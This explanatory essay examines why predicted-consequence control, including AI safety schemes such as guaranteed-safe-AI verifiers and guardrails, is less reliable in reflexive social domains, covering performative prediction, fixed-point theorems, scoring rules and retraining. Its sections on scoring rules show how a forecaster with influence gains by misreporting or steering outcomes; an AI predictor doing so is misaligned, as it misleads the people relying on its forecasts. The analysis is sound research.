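# Why predicted consequences are a weaker means of control over social outcomes than over physical ones

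## What is control through predicted consequences, and why might it work less well on people?

Consequence-based control means choosing, allowing or blocking actions according to the outcomes a model predicts for them. Engineers run reservoirs and power grids this way. Central banks do something similar when they set interest rates using inflation forecasts, and some researchers want to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe by allowing only actions whose predicted results are acceptable. Since the 1920s, a number of economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued that the method is less reliable when the outcome depends on people, because people can learn about the forecasts and rules aimed at them and may then act differently.

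### The parts of the scheme

Control through predicted consequences first needs a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. The model can be a set of physical equations, a statistical fit to past records, a neural network or an official's trained judgement. It gives p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world passes into state s′ if someone takes action a in state s. This is a conditional forecast. Unlike an ordinary weather forecast, which covers one future, a world model has to cover a future for each action under consideration.

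Next, a criterion on outcomes marks some states as acceptable and others as not. Finally, a rule uses the predictions to decide which actions are permitted. A common form permits action a only if the predicted probability of a harmful outcome H is below a threshold α, that is, if P(H | s, a) < α.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the work in nearly the same way. They call the criterion a "safety specification" and give the last job to a "verifier", which supplies a proof or a probability bound that the AI system meets the specification. The bound holds only relative to the world model, so they require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. That includes people's reactions where they are relevant. A guardrail is a small-scale version of this scheme. It blocks an AI system's output when the predicted probability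 of harm is above a set threshold. *SeerGuard* (2026), for instance, predicts what an action on a phone screen will lead to before an AI agent carries it out.

This kind of control therefore depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that a planner searching for the best-looking action can end up favouring actions about which the model is too optimistic. These errors do not average out, because the search selects for them.

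A controller that uses the scheme day after day is in effect following a policy rule, a standing rule for turning what it observes into action. People affected by the controller can learn the rule as well as its individual actions.

### A dam gate and a bank rescue

Heavy rain is filling the reservoir of a hypothetical dam, and the operator must decide how far to open a gate. Her world model is a set of hydraulic equations that predicts, for each possible opening, the water level at a downstream town six hours later. The criterion is that the river must stay below the top of the town's levee, and the rule permits any opening for which the model's estimated chance of overtopping is under one in a thousand. The model may well be wrong, for example because the rainfall estimate is off or silt has raised the river bed since the last survey. But publishing the forecast doesn't change how much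 water a given release sends down the valley. Residents who read it may move their cars, which would reduce the damage but not change the river level.

In an invented example, depositors have been withdrawing 200 million a day from a bank, and the central bank is considering a rescue loan. Its economists have fitted a model to earlier withdrawals, and the model predicts that 2 billion will cover ten days, long enough for the bank to sell assets and pay everyone. The criterion is that the bank stays open, and the rule is to lend when the predicted chance of survival exceeds 95%. The central bank announces the loan. Depositors may conclude that their money is safe and stop withdrawing, leaving most of the 2 billion unused. Or they may conclude that a bank needing 2 billion is in worse shape than they had thought, and withdraw the whole sum by the following evening. The loan and the balance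 sheet are the same in both cases, but depositors interpret the announcement differently. The record of earlier withdrawals holds little information about how they will interpret it, because the people who made those withdrawals had heard no such announcement.

The deposits belong to a reflexive domain, which is a part of the world whose behaviour depends on what the agents in it believe about the forecasts, models or rules applied to them. The river level does not depend on such beliefs over six hours. A physical quantity can still fall inside a reflexive domain if people's actions help cause it and they have time to act. For example, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather.

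### How people upset a prediction

People can make a prediction wrong by reacting to a published forecast, adapting to a policy rule, or inventing responses that don't appear in past data.

Reactions to a published forecast are the most familiar of these. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to it and makes the traffic heavier. This forecast is self-defeating, meaning that it would have been true if no one had reacted to it. The paper also describes a self-fulfilling forecast, one that would have been false without the reaction. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

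Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had meant to stay at home turn out to vote for him. Now Smith is nine votes behind and needs all ten coins. The announcement has turned a forecast that was almost certainly false into one that is almost certainly true, yet because a sliver of chance remains, a strict definition would not count it as self-fulfilling. Kopec's remedy is to call a prediction "weakly reflexive" whenever its publication changes the probability of the predicted event. That makes reflexivity a matter of degree, which suits a controller better,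 since a controller needs to know how far the probability moves. (Whether some forecast can survive its own publication, a so-called fixed point, is a separate and more mathematical matter.)

People can adapt to a policy rule without seeing a published forecast. Suppose the central bank has rescued three banks in five years. Managers at other banks notice, hold less cash and lend more freely, and a model of bank failure that economists fitted to cautious banks now understates the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example from driving. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its developers may infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That can stop being true if human drivers get used to how such cars behave and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

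Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, express this in notation. Standard models of sequential decision-making assume transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that do not depend on the controller's policy π. Once other agents observe the policy and adjust, the probabilities become P_π(s′ | s, a), even though the underlying laws of physics have not changed. The same action in the same state can then have different consequences under a different policy. Economists know a version of this as the Lucas critique.

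People's ability to invent new behaviour is harder to put in a formula. Depositors who once had to queue at the bank may one day organise a mass withdrawal by group chat in an afternoon, and records of past queues contain no example of this. Trivedi and colleagues argue that large-scale deployment of capable AI creates strategic situations that have never existed, so nobody can observe in advance how a system will fare among people who know it is there. But they expect individuals to change their habits, institutions to revise their rules and other algorithms to retrain, and they describe these adaptations as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". How much a controller can do by predicting only the kind of adaptation depends on how finely its criterion separates good outcomes from bad.

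A controller can prevent people from reacting to a forecast by keeping it private. Keeping a rule private does much less to stop people from adapting to it, because they can work out the rule from the decisions it produces. Neither secrecy nor a longer record of past behavior helps much when people invent a new response, so the controller has to watch for it and revise the model afterwards.

### Feedback, non-stationarity, chaos and unforecastability

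Discussions often run together four properties that can occur separately. Feedback means that a system's output returns to it as an input. A thermostat works by feedback, which makes the room's temperature easier to predict. A system is non-stationary when the relation between action and outcome changes over time, so that past data mislead. Silt in a river bed will change that relation whatever anyone believes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same distinction for machine learning. Data can drift for many reasons, and performative prediction, the theory of predictions that change the data they are meant to predict, deals with the drift caused by deploying the model itself. Trivedi and colleagues call non-stationarity "endogenous" when it comes from other agents' responses to the deployed policy.

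A chaotic system is sensitive to its starting conditions, so two nearly identical states evolve under the same fixed laws into very different ones. A chaotic system can still be stationary, as a double pendulum is, because its laws never change. An outcome is unforecastable, whatever the cause, when no available method predicts it usefully better than quoting the average does. Nobody can forecast when a given radioactive atom will decay, although physicists know the half-life of a large sample very precisely.

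Reflexivity by definition involves feedback, since beliefs about a forecast or rule must affect the outcome, but it does not by definition involve the other three. An economist whose announcement is enough to break a bank can forecast the collapse with great confidence. Depositors who have lived under one rescue rule for decades may respond to it the same way every time. Anyone who argues from reflexivity to drifting data or hopeless forecasts therefore needs to state the intermediate steps.

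### From Morgenstern to two kinds of chaos

Oskar Morgenstern, the Austrian economist who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, gave an early and severe version of the argument in his 1928 thesis on economic forecasting. Walter Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, describes two objections in the thesis. The first was that the economy is too complex to show the regular patterns in the Harvard Economic Service's business-cycle curves. The second was that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". More data might in principle answer the first objection, but no amount would answer the second. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that Morgenstern explicitly contrasted forecasts of natural events with forecasts of social ones.

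His illustration came from Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes takes a train to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. If Moriarty will expect him at Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can foresee that, so Holmes should stay on after all, and the reasoning continues without end. The story fits opponents better than it fits readers of an economic forecast. Holmes and Moriarty each gain by making the other's prediction wrong, whereas most readers of a forecast only want to act sensibly on it.

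In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) examined forecasts that come true because people believe them. In his parable, the imaginary Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and make it so by withdrawing their money. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Merton held that predictions influence events in this way only in human affairs. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, for example, do not alter its orbit. He also saw that the prophet will cite the bank's collapse as proof of having been right. Kopec later made this point about evidence exact. If publishing a forecast is sure to bring the event about, the event is equally probable whether the underlying theory is true or false, so observing it is no evidence either way. This is a problem for control through predicted consequences,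 because a controller normally trusts a world model on the basis of its successful predictions.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the name "Oedipus effect" to the influence of a prediction on the predicted event, after the oracle whose prophecy helped to fulfil itself. Lowe's *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (2018) recounts that Popper asked in 1957 whether the effect endangered objective prediction in social science, and that the philosophical debate that followed had died down by the end of the 1970s. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper recalls that he once believed the effect separated the social from the natural sciences. He gave up this belief because, he writes, expectations also help to bring about what they anticipate in biology, "even in molecular biology". He offers no example in the passage, and he uses "expectation" broadly, to include adjustments that an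 amoeba has evolved. Still, his claim directly contradicts Merton's view that no such effect exists in nature.

Many readers know the idea from the historian Harari's *Sapiens*, where he distinguishes "level one" chaos, such as weather, which does not react to predictions about it, from "level two" chaos, such as markets, which does. If an infallible program predicts that oil at $90 a barrel will cost $100 tomorrow, traders buy at once, the price reaches $100 today, and nobody knows what it will be tomorrow. Harari concludes that nobody can ever predict such systems accurately. The term "level two chaos" combines two separate properties, since a market could react to forecasts without being chaotic.

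In another of Harari's stories, President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt buys a forecast of revolution in 2010. He cuts taxes, hands out money and strengthens the secret police, and no revolution comes. The forecast was wrong, but the conditional forecast behind it, that a revolution would break out if Mubarak did nothing, may have been correct, and it was useful to Mubarak. Control depends on conditional forecasts, so a prediction that defeats itself is not necessarily a failure of control.

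### The argument in five steps

Put together, these strands give an argument about consequence-based control in general:

1. People act on their beliefs, including beliefs about the forecasts and rules aimed at them.
2. So outcomes in a reflexive domain depend on the world model and the policy rule in use, as well as on the action.
3. So data from an earlier model or rule mislead, and a forecast that stays correct after people have reacted to it may not exist, or may exist without anyone's finding it.
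4. Physical systems lack this dependence.
5. So control through predicted consequences is less reliable in social domains than in physical ones.

"Reliable" here means that the actions the rule permits meet the criterion about as often as the model predicted. The conclusion is comparative, so it is consistent with dams failing and with some rescues going exactly to plan. The following sections test the five steps against theorems, economic history, the measured accuracy of past forecasts, and physical interventions that also produce feedback.

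## Can a forecast be correct if people react to it?

A forecast can often be correct even if people react to it, provided the forecaster allows for the reaction before publishing. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that at least one forecast will still be correct after it is published whenever the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and people's response varies continuously with the published number. Herbert Simon published a version for elections the same year. The theorem counts against Morgenstern's earlier view that a widely accepted economic forecast was bound to fail, and against the third step of the argument, that a correct forecast may not exist. But its conditions do not always hold, and much of the later work is about cases where they don't.

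### The 1954 theorem

Wheat growers plant more when they expect a high price. Suppose that this spring they expect $10 a bushel and are planting so much that the price at harvest will be $4. An economist publishes a forecast of $4. The growers believe her and move land to other crops, and the price ends up at $7. Her forecast would have been true if she had not published it. The philosopher R. C. Buck told a similar story, without the numbers, in 1963, and *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) still uses it as the standard case.

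The economist can do better if she knows the growers' reaction function, R(p), which gives the actual price for each forecast p that she might publish. Let it be

R(p) = 9 − 0.5p.

If growers expect a wheat price of $10, the price ends up at $4, and if they expect $4, it ends up at $7. In general, if they expect a price p, the resulting price is R(p) = 9 − 0.5p. To be correct, the forecaster needs a fixed point, a forecast for which R(p) = p. Solving 9 − 0.5p = p gives p = 6. If she publishes $6, growers plant just enough wheat to make the price $6.

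A graph can show why a fixed point must exist. The horizontal axis is the forecast, the vertical axis is the actual price, and a curve shows the price that results from each forecast. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. If the price can never fall below some limit k, the curve must be on or above the diagonal at a forecast of k. If the price can never exceed K, the curve must be on or below the diagonal at a forecast of K. A curve without gaps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere between k and K. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several variables, such as the prices of wheat and maize.

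Simon considered voters who desert a candidate because she looks sure to win, or flock to her for the same reason. Suppose that a candidate would get 52% of the vote without a published forecast, and that each point above 50% in a published forecast lowers her share by 1.5 points because supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 52%, she gets 49% and loses. Near an even split, the reaction function is R(p) = 52 − 1.5(p − 50). Its fixed point is 50.8%, so a pollster who publishes that figure will be right, and the candidate will win.

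In both examples, the correct forecast differs from what would have happened without it. The economist's forecast of $6 wheat is accurate, but the price would have been $4 if the forecast hadn't been published. A controller therefore has to count publishing a forecast among its actions.

Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a perfect private forecast is possible, in order to isolate the effect of publication. They argued that the reaction must then be knowable too, because anyone who can forecast privately already knows how people form expectations and act on them. But a private forecast requires less knowledge than that. To forecast $4 privately, the economist only has to know what growers do when they expect $10, which is one point on the line. To find the fixed point, she has to know what they would do at expectations they may never have held. If she gets this wrong, how far off her published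 forecast is depends on how strongly they react. If she takes the slope to be −0.4 instead of −0.5, she will publish about $5.71 and see a price of $6.14. That error of about $0.43 is much smaller than the $3 error from ignoring the reaction altogether.

### When the reaction jumps

The theorem requires a continuous reaction function, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden change in the outcome. Suppose instead that all growers have similar costs and that wheat is profitable only at $5 or more. If the forecast is below $5, nearly all of them plant something else and the price is $8. If it is $5 or more, nearly all of them plant wheat and the price is $3. Every forecast below $5 is too low and every forecast of $5 or more is too high, so no single forecast is right. The closest is $5, which is $2 too high.

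Grunberg and Modigliani thought that real cases normally meet the conditions of their theorem. Harel collects objections from several critics. In 1982 K. E. Aubert pointed out that vote shares come in steps. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can get 40% or 50% but not 42%, so the reaction function cannot be continuous. The same year, Øfsti and Østerberg noted that people read forecasts as round numbers, and that few voters would distinguish 42.8752% from 43%. In 1995 Henshel argued that shops charge $39.99 instead of $40 because many customers balk at $40, and that if the shops are right, demand drops abruptly at that price. He suggested that the theorem might be logically flawless but apply to no real cases.

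Some of these objections matter more than others. Where a jump carries the reaction function across the diagonal, the errors just before and just after it add up to the size of the jump, so the forecaster can get within about half the jump's size. (In the wheat market the errors are $3 and $2, and the jump is $5.) If voters change their minds one at a time, Aubert's jumps are a single vote each, which matters in a town of ten but hardly at all in a country of millions. Rounding also matters little, since a pollster who publishes 51% instead of 50.8% will see a result of 50.5%. Henshel's thresholds are more serious, because many people may change their behavior at the same number.

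A jump can remove the fixed point only if the outcome drops suddenly as the forecast rises. If a higher forecast always produces a higher outcome, as with a bandwagon, every jump is upward. The function still starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an upward jump cannot take it from above to below, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

A controller may not need a fixed point. If the goal is only to keep wheat under $10, a forecast of "between $3 and $8" is precise enough to act on, and it is true however growers react to it.

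### Spoilers and inventors

Harel sorts self-defeating reactions by whether the forecaster can predict them and whether the people reacting are trying to falsify the forecast. If nobody is trying to falsify it, he calls a predictable reaction weak and an unpredictable one strong. He calls a reaction vicious if its purpose is to falsify the forecast, whether or not it is predictable.

The wheat growers' reaction is weak, since they only want to make a living. The theorem still holds for weak reactions as long as they are continuous. If the reactions jump, a correct forecast may or may not exist, and Harel concludes that one has to examine each case.

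Vicious reactions defeat the theorem outright. Grunberg and Modigliani conceded this themselves, comparing the forecaster to someone who plays matching coins and has to show her coin first. Harel models it as a game in which the forecaster publishes a number and an opponent who controls the outcome then picks any other number. (Repeating such a game gives the forecaster a chance to learn, which is a separate question.)

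Grunberg and Modigliani thought such cases too rare to matter in practice. Harel disagrees. He suggests that growers under a price cap might hold back wheat to discredit an official who had forecast that enough would be supplied at the capped price, and he points to shortages that followed food price caps in Hungary. But he admits that other explanations fit and that firms would hide any such scheme. A price cap makes wheat less profitable to supply, so a textbook economist would expect a shortage even if no grower had heard the forecast. The game also gives the opponent control over the outcome, which no single grower has. Vicious reactions are a greater worry where one party has that control, as when a government has read a rival's forecast of what the government will do next.

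Harel's boldest claim is about strong reactions, in which people respond in ways nobody has thought of before. He holds that no earlier data could have led anyone to expect them. He quotes the economist Bruno Frey, who wrote that innovative reactions are "by definition not predictable", because otherwise people would already have used them. In Harel's example, a physicist calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and she is right that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a technology that stops it. Harel concludes that creative reactions make the reaction function undefinable, so a correct published forecast is never possible.

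That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem requires the reaction function to exist, not that anyone be able to write it down. If there is a fact about how probable an impact would be after each forecast the physicist might publish, the function exists, and creativity only makes its fixed point harder to find. She also doesn't have to foresee an invention to foresee its effect. She could not have described the engineer's device, but she could have estimated the chance that somebody would find one in 100 days with the whole world's resources, and lowered her published probability of impact accordingly.

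Her estimate might be poor, since she has no similar cases to go on, but how poor such estimates are varies by subject. For decades, traffic engineers have watched drivers find ways around closed roads, so they can say roughly how many will do so without knowing which side streets they will find. Harel grants that the difficulty is not unique to forecasts, since people also invent things when nobody has predicted anything. He adds that a forecast can prompt inventions that would otherwise have been very unlikely, and the asteroid story supports that.

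### Right on average, wrong every time

If a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump, a forecaster can still match outcomes on average by randomising. In the broken wheat market, suppose the economist publishes a number just under $5 with probability 0.4, which leads to a price of $8, and exactly $5 with probability 0.6, which leads to a price of $3. The average price is 0.4 × $8 + 0.6 × $3 = $5, and the average forecast is almost the same, but each forecast misses by at least $2.

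*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* contains a general theorem of this kind. Forecasts are calibrated if they match outcomes on average, so that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. The theorem states that a forecaster can always find a randomised rule that is calibrated in a suitable sense, however people react, provided that the outcome is bounded. The reaction function need not be continuous, and the forecaster need not know it in advance. The formal requirement is

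|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen set,

where x is what the forecaster knows about the case, p is the forecast, y is the outcome and ε is a small tolerance. The test c = 1 compares the overall averages, which is all that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked for. Other tests compare the averages within groups, for instance among large farms or among forecasts close to 70%.

The forecaster finds the rule over many rounds. Before each forecast, an algorithm adds up the past errors, giving more weight to those made in similar cases and at similar forecasts, and picks a forecast at which the weighted sum is zero. The weights vary continuously with the forecast, so if the sum is positive at some forecasts and negative at others, it must be zero somewhere in between. If the sum has the same sign at every forecast, the algorithm picks the highest or lowest possible one. Grunberg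 and Modigliani had to assume continuity in people's behaviour, but here the forecaster builds it into her own calculation. Over n rounds, the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

This round-by-round guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. It is relevant to Harel's claim about creativity because an adversary who can choose any outcome can be as inventive as he likes. But the guarantee applies to averages over a long run of forecasts, so it doesn't help with a single forecast, such as one about an asteroid.

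Calibration in this sense is also a modest achievement. The paper's algorithm covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and such tests cannot separate $5 from a number very slightly below it. Anyone who separates the two in the wheat market will find that the price is always $3 after a forecast of $5 and always $8 after the slightly lower one. The mean squared error of the economist's forecasts is 0.4 × 3² + 0.6 × 2² = 6, which equals the variance of the price, so her forecasts explain none of the variation. Publishing $5 every year would reduce the squared error to 4.

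The gap is much wider in an example from the paper. If the published probability p is at most one half, the event happens with probability p + 0.01. If p is higher, it happens with probability p − 0.01. A forecaster who randomizes evenly between one half and a number just above it passes every continuous test in the limit, but her expected squared error is about 0.25, no better than that of someone who forecasts 50% for every coin toss. If she published 0 or 1 instead, the outcome would nearly always match her forecast, and her expected squared error would be 0.01.

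Forecasts that are calibrated on average are a poor basis for control, because a controller acts on individual forecasts. Suppose a ministry pays growers support whenever the economist forecasts a price under $4. Her calibrated forecasts are always about $5, so the ministry never pays, even though the price falls to $3 in six years out of ten.

### Several forecasts that would all come true

When people move towards a forecast, the trouble may be that too many forecasts would come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability of a run becomes

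f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the newspaper can publish any of them and be exactly right. It can't use accuracy to choose between them, yet a run is nine times as likely after the highest forecast as after the lowest. When the newspaper picks a forecast, it is also choosing how likely a run is, whether or not its editors see it that way.

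There is exactly one fixed point if people damp the forecast, so that moving it by one point always moves the outcome by some fixed fraction of a point. The wheat growers do this, since each extra dollar in the forecast changes the price by 50 cents. There can be several fixed points only if people amplify the forecast over some range. The bank's depositors do this around 60%, so a small error there grows. If the newspaper publishes 70%, the actual probability is 71.8%, and if it publishes 50%, the actual probability is 47.6%.

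Harel sets self-fulfilling reactions aside as harmless because he is asking only whether reactions make accurate prediction harder. But they are dangerous when forecasts are used for control, as Merton's parable of the bank showed. Even when publishing a forecast only changes the probability of the outcome, it also changes how strongly a correct forecast supports the forecaster's theory. In Kopec's examples of three-voter elections, an analyst's theory is that voter A will back candidate X, and she forecasts that X will win. If she keeps the forecast to herself, X is three times as likely to win if the theory is true as if it is false. If announcing the forecast wins voter B over to X, the ratio falls to two. With other reactions, it rises to four or falls to three quarters. At three quarters, a correct forecast is evidence against the theory.

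### What scoring rules reward

If a forecaster has several accurate forecasts to choose from, or one that is hard to find, her incentives affect which forecast she gives. The usual way to reward forecasters is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score if she reports what she believes. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The loss function that developers use to train language models on text corresponds to another proper rule, the logarithmic score. The guarantee that honest reporting scores best assumes that the forecast does not affect the event.

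A simple bank run shows what goes wrong without that assumption. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.3 + 0.5p when the newspaper publishes a forecast of p. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting probability, is 60%, and publishing it gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the probability rises to 80% and the expected penalty falls to 0.20, the lowest for any forecast. The newspaper therefore gets its best expected score from a forecast that is 20 points too high and makes a run more likely than the accurate forecast would.

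This is because the expected penalty has two parts. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the penalty is (p − q)², which measures inaccuracy, plus q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the inaccuracy, but one with influence can also push the event towards certainty, and may gain more from that than she loses by misreporting. In the example, she accepts 0.04 of inaccuracy to reduce the unpredictability from 0.24 to 0.16.

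A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest report gets the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there are reaction functions with a single fixed point (a forecast that remains correct after people react to it) where the forecaster can score higher by publishing something else. For smooth reaction functions drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also simulated 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes. On average, the straight-line distance from the published probabilities was 0.10 to the actual ones and 0.15 to the fixed point. These are simplified cases, but the errors are large enough to matter to anyone working with a safety threshold of a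 few per cent.

Events with only two outcomes are a partial exception. If the person paying for the forecast knows a limit on how strongly it can affect the event, she can design a payment rule under which the forecaster's best report is as close to accurate as she likes. But she might then have to pay millions for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can achieve this, and some error remains that grows with the forecaster's influence.

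Oesterheld and colleagues find more promise in procedures that give the forecaster no incentive to influence the outcome. One is to hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast to match them, then let people react and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a fixed point, where the forecast remains correct after people react to it. If there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the forecaster reaches, and nothing ensures that it is a good one.

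### Forecasting what follows from an action

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by publishing a conditional forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a simplified COVID-19 epidemic in which policymakers order social distancing if the published probability of many cases is above 50%. A forecast of 80% triggers the order, so few cases follow, while a forecast of 20% does not, so many follow. No probability is correct, for the same reason that no wheat price was correct when growers all switched at $5. The forecaster can instead predict that there will be few cases with distancing and many without it.

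Suppose a forecaster predicts that an epidemic will cause many cases without social distancing and few with it. Policymakers read the forecast and order distancing, and few cases follow. Both predictions were true before publication and remain true afterwards. The forecast changed the outcome only by changing which condition applied.

For this to work, the forecast must make no further difference to the outcome once the action is given. Boeken and colleagues write the requirement as

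P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the action and do(F) means that someone publishes the forecast F. They prove that if one knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the action blocks every path that links the forecast to the outcome. There are two ways in which it can fail to do so.

People may react to the forecast in some way other than the action it names. Suppose the forecaster publishes "12,000 cases a day without an order" and frightened readers choose to stay at home. If the actual number without an order is 12,000 − 0.5p, where p is the published forecast, only 6,000 cases follow. A forecast of 8,000 would be correct, but to find it the forecaster has to account for readers' reactions, as Grunberg and Modigliani's economist would. If all readers take fright at the same number, there may be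 no correct forecast. She could also make the forecast conditional on how many people stay at home, but policymakers cannot simply order that.

The other failure occurs when the action and the outcome share a hidden cause. Suppose ministers also receive confidential hospital reports, and order distancing if either the reports or the published forecast looks bad enough. If they order it after a mild forecast, the reports must have been alarming, so cases will probably be high. If they order it after a grim forecast, the reports may have been reassuring. The number of cases that follow an order therefore depends on the preceding forecast, even if only the ministers read it. Distancing would still have a definite effect if ministers imposed it regardless of the reports, and a controller needs to know that effect, but the record of past orders does not measure it directly.

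A forecast is easier to get right if it is kept private, because people then see only the action. But a central bank considering a rescue loan would still have to predict how depositors will interpret the loan, and the bank can't learn this by making its forecast conditional on the loan.

Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to mislead, because nobody can check her forecasts for actions that weren't taken. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads him to choose the better option and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If she instead says that the better option succeeds only 20% of the time, he chooses the worse one, and her expected penalty falls to about 0.19 because that option's outcome is more predictable.

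Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes using two or more forecasters and subtracting from each one's score the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable option, because doing so raises her rivals' scores as much as her own. Hudson proves that, with a suitable decision rule, the decision-maker chooses the option he would prefer if he knew the true probabilities, and the forecasters are honest about that option. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows them.

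## Can a predictor learn to be accurate while people learn about the predictor?

A predictor can learn to be accurate by trial and error if people always respond to a given forecast the same way and don't respond too strongly. The few measurements of voters' reactions to forecasts suggest that these are usually weak enough. If people are also learning about the predictor, the two sides can still learn to predict each other, but only if each assigns some probability from the start to what the other will actually do. This condition is hard to meet when one side gains by being unpredictable.

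### Publishing last year's price

The economist who forecast wheat prices could find the one correct forecast, $6, because she knew the growers' reaction function, R(p) = 9 − 0.5p. She could also reach it without knowing the function, by publishing the previous year's price as each new forecast. If she starts at $4, her first five forecasts are $4, $7, $5.50, $6.25 and $5.875, which approach $6. Each error is half the size of the one before because each extra dollar in the forecast lowers the price by 50 cents.

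If the growers react three times as strongly, so that R(p) = 15 − 1.5p, the correct forecast is still $6, but the same procedure moves further from it at each step. Starting from $5, she publishes $5, $7.50, $3.75 and $9.375, and each error is one and a half times as large as the last. If she instead publishes the average of all the prices she has seen so far, her forecasts approach $6, going from $5 to $7.50, $5.63, $5.94 and $5.98.

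Averaging works here because growers push the price in the opposite direction from the forecast. It doesn't help when people amplify the forecast, as the bank depositors did around a published risk of 60%. If the newspaper could observe how often such banks suffer runs and kept publishing the latest figure, its forecasts would fall to 10% if the first was 59% and rise to 90% if the first was 61%, and they would end up accurate in both cases.

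### When retraining settles down

Companies do something similar when they retrain a model on recent data. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, working with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, proved a general condition under which this settles down. They describe people's reactions with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. For a credit-scoring model, a data point z is one applicant's financial record together with whether she defaulted. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest expected loss ℓ on the data that the previous model brought about:

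θ_new = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] for z drawn from D(θ_old).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss, with each model judged on the data it would bring about. Stable and optimal models can differ, as they did for the newspaper whose forecast made a bank run more likely. Its stable forecast of 60% was accurate, but a forecast of 100% had the lowest expected penalty. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model produces always support keeping it, even when a better model exists.

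Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly people react to a change in the model. If two models differ by one unit, the data distributions they bring about differ by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. When the data shift by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β. The minimum curvature of the loss is γ, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of a well-defined minimum.

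The proof tracks how a change in the model affects the next round of retraining. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the model that minimises the loss by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that number. At 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. For a wheat forecaster who minimises squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that a one-dollar change in the forecast must move the price by less than a dollar.

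Above the threshold, retraining can fail, and a cleverer method may not help. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), a problem that probably has no fast general solution. This holds even when the loss is squared error and people respond linearly to the model. The result covers the worst case among models with many parameters, but when the only prediction is a single wheat price, a forecaster can find the fixed point by trying a few forecasts.

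### Cutoffs and mixtures of models

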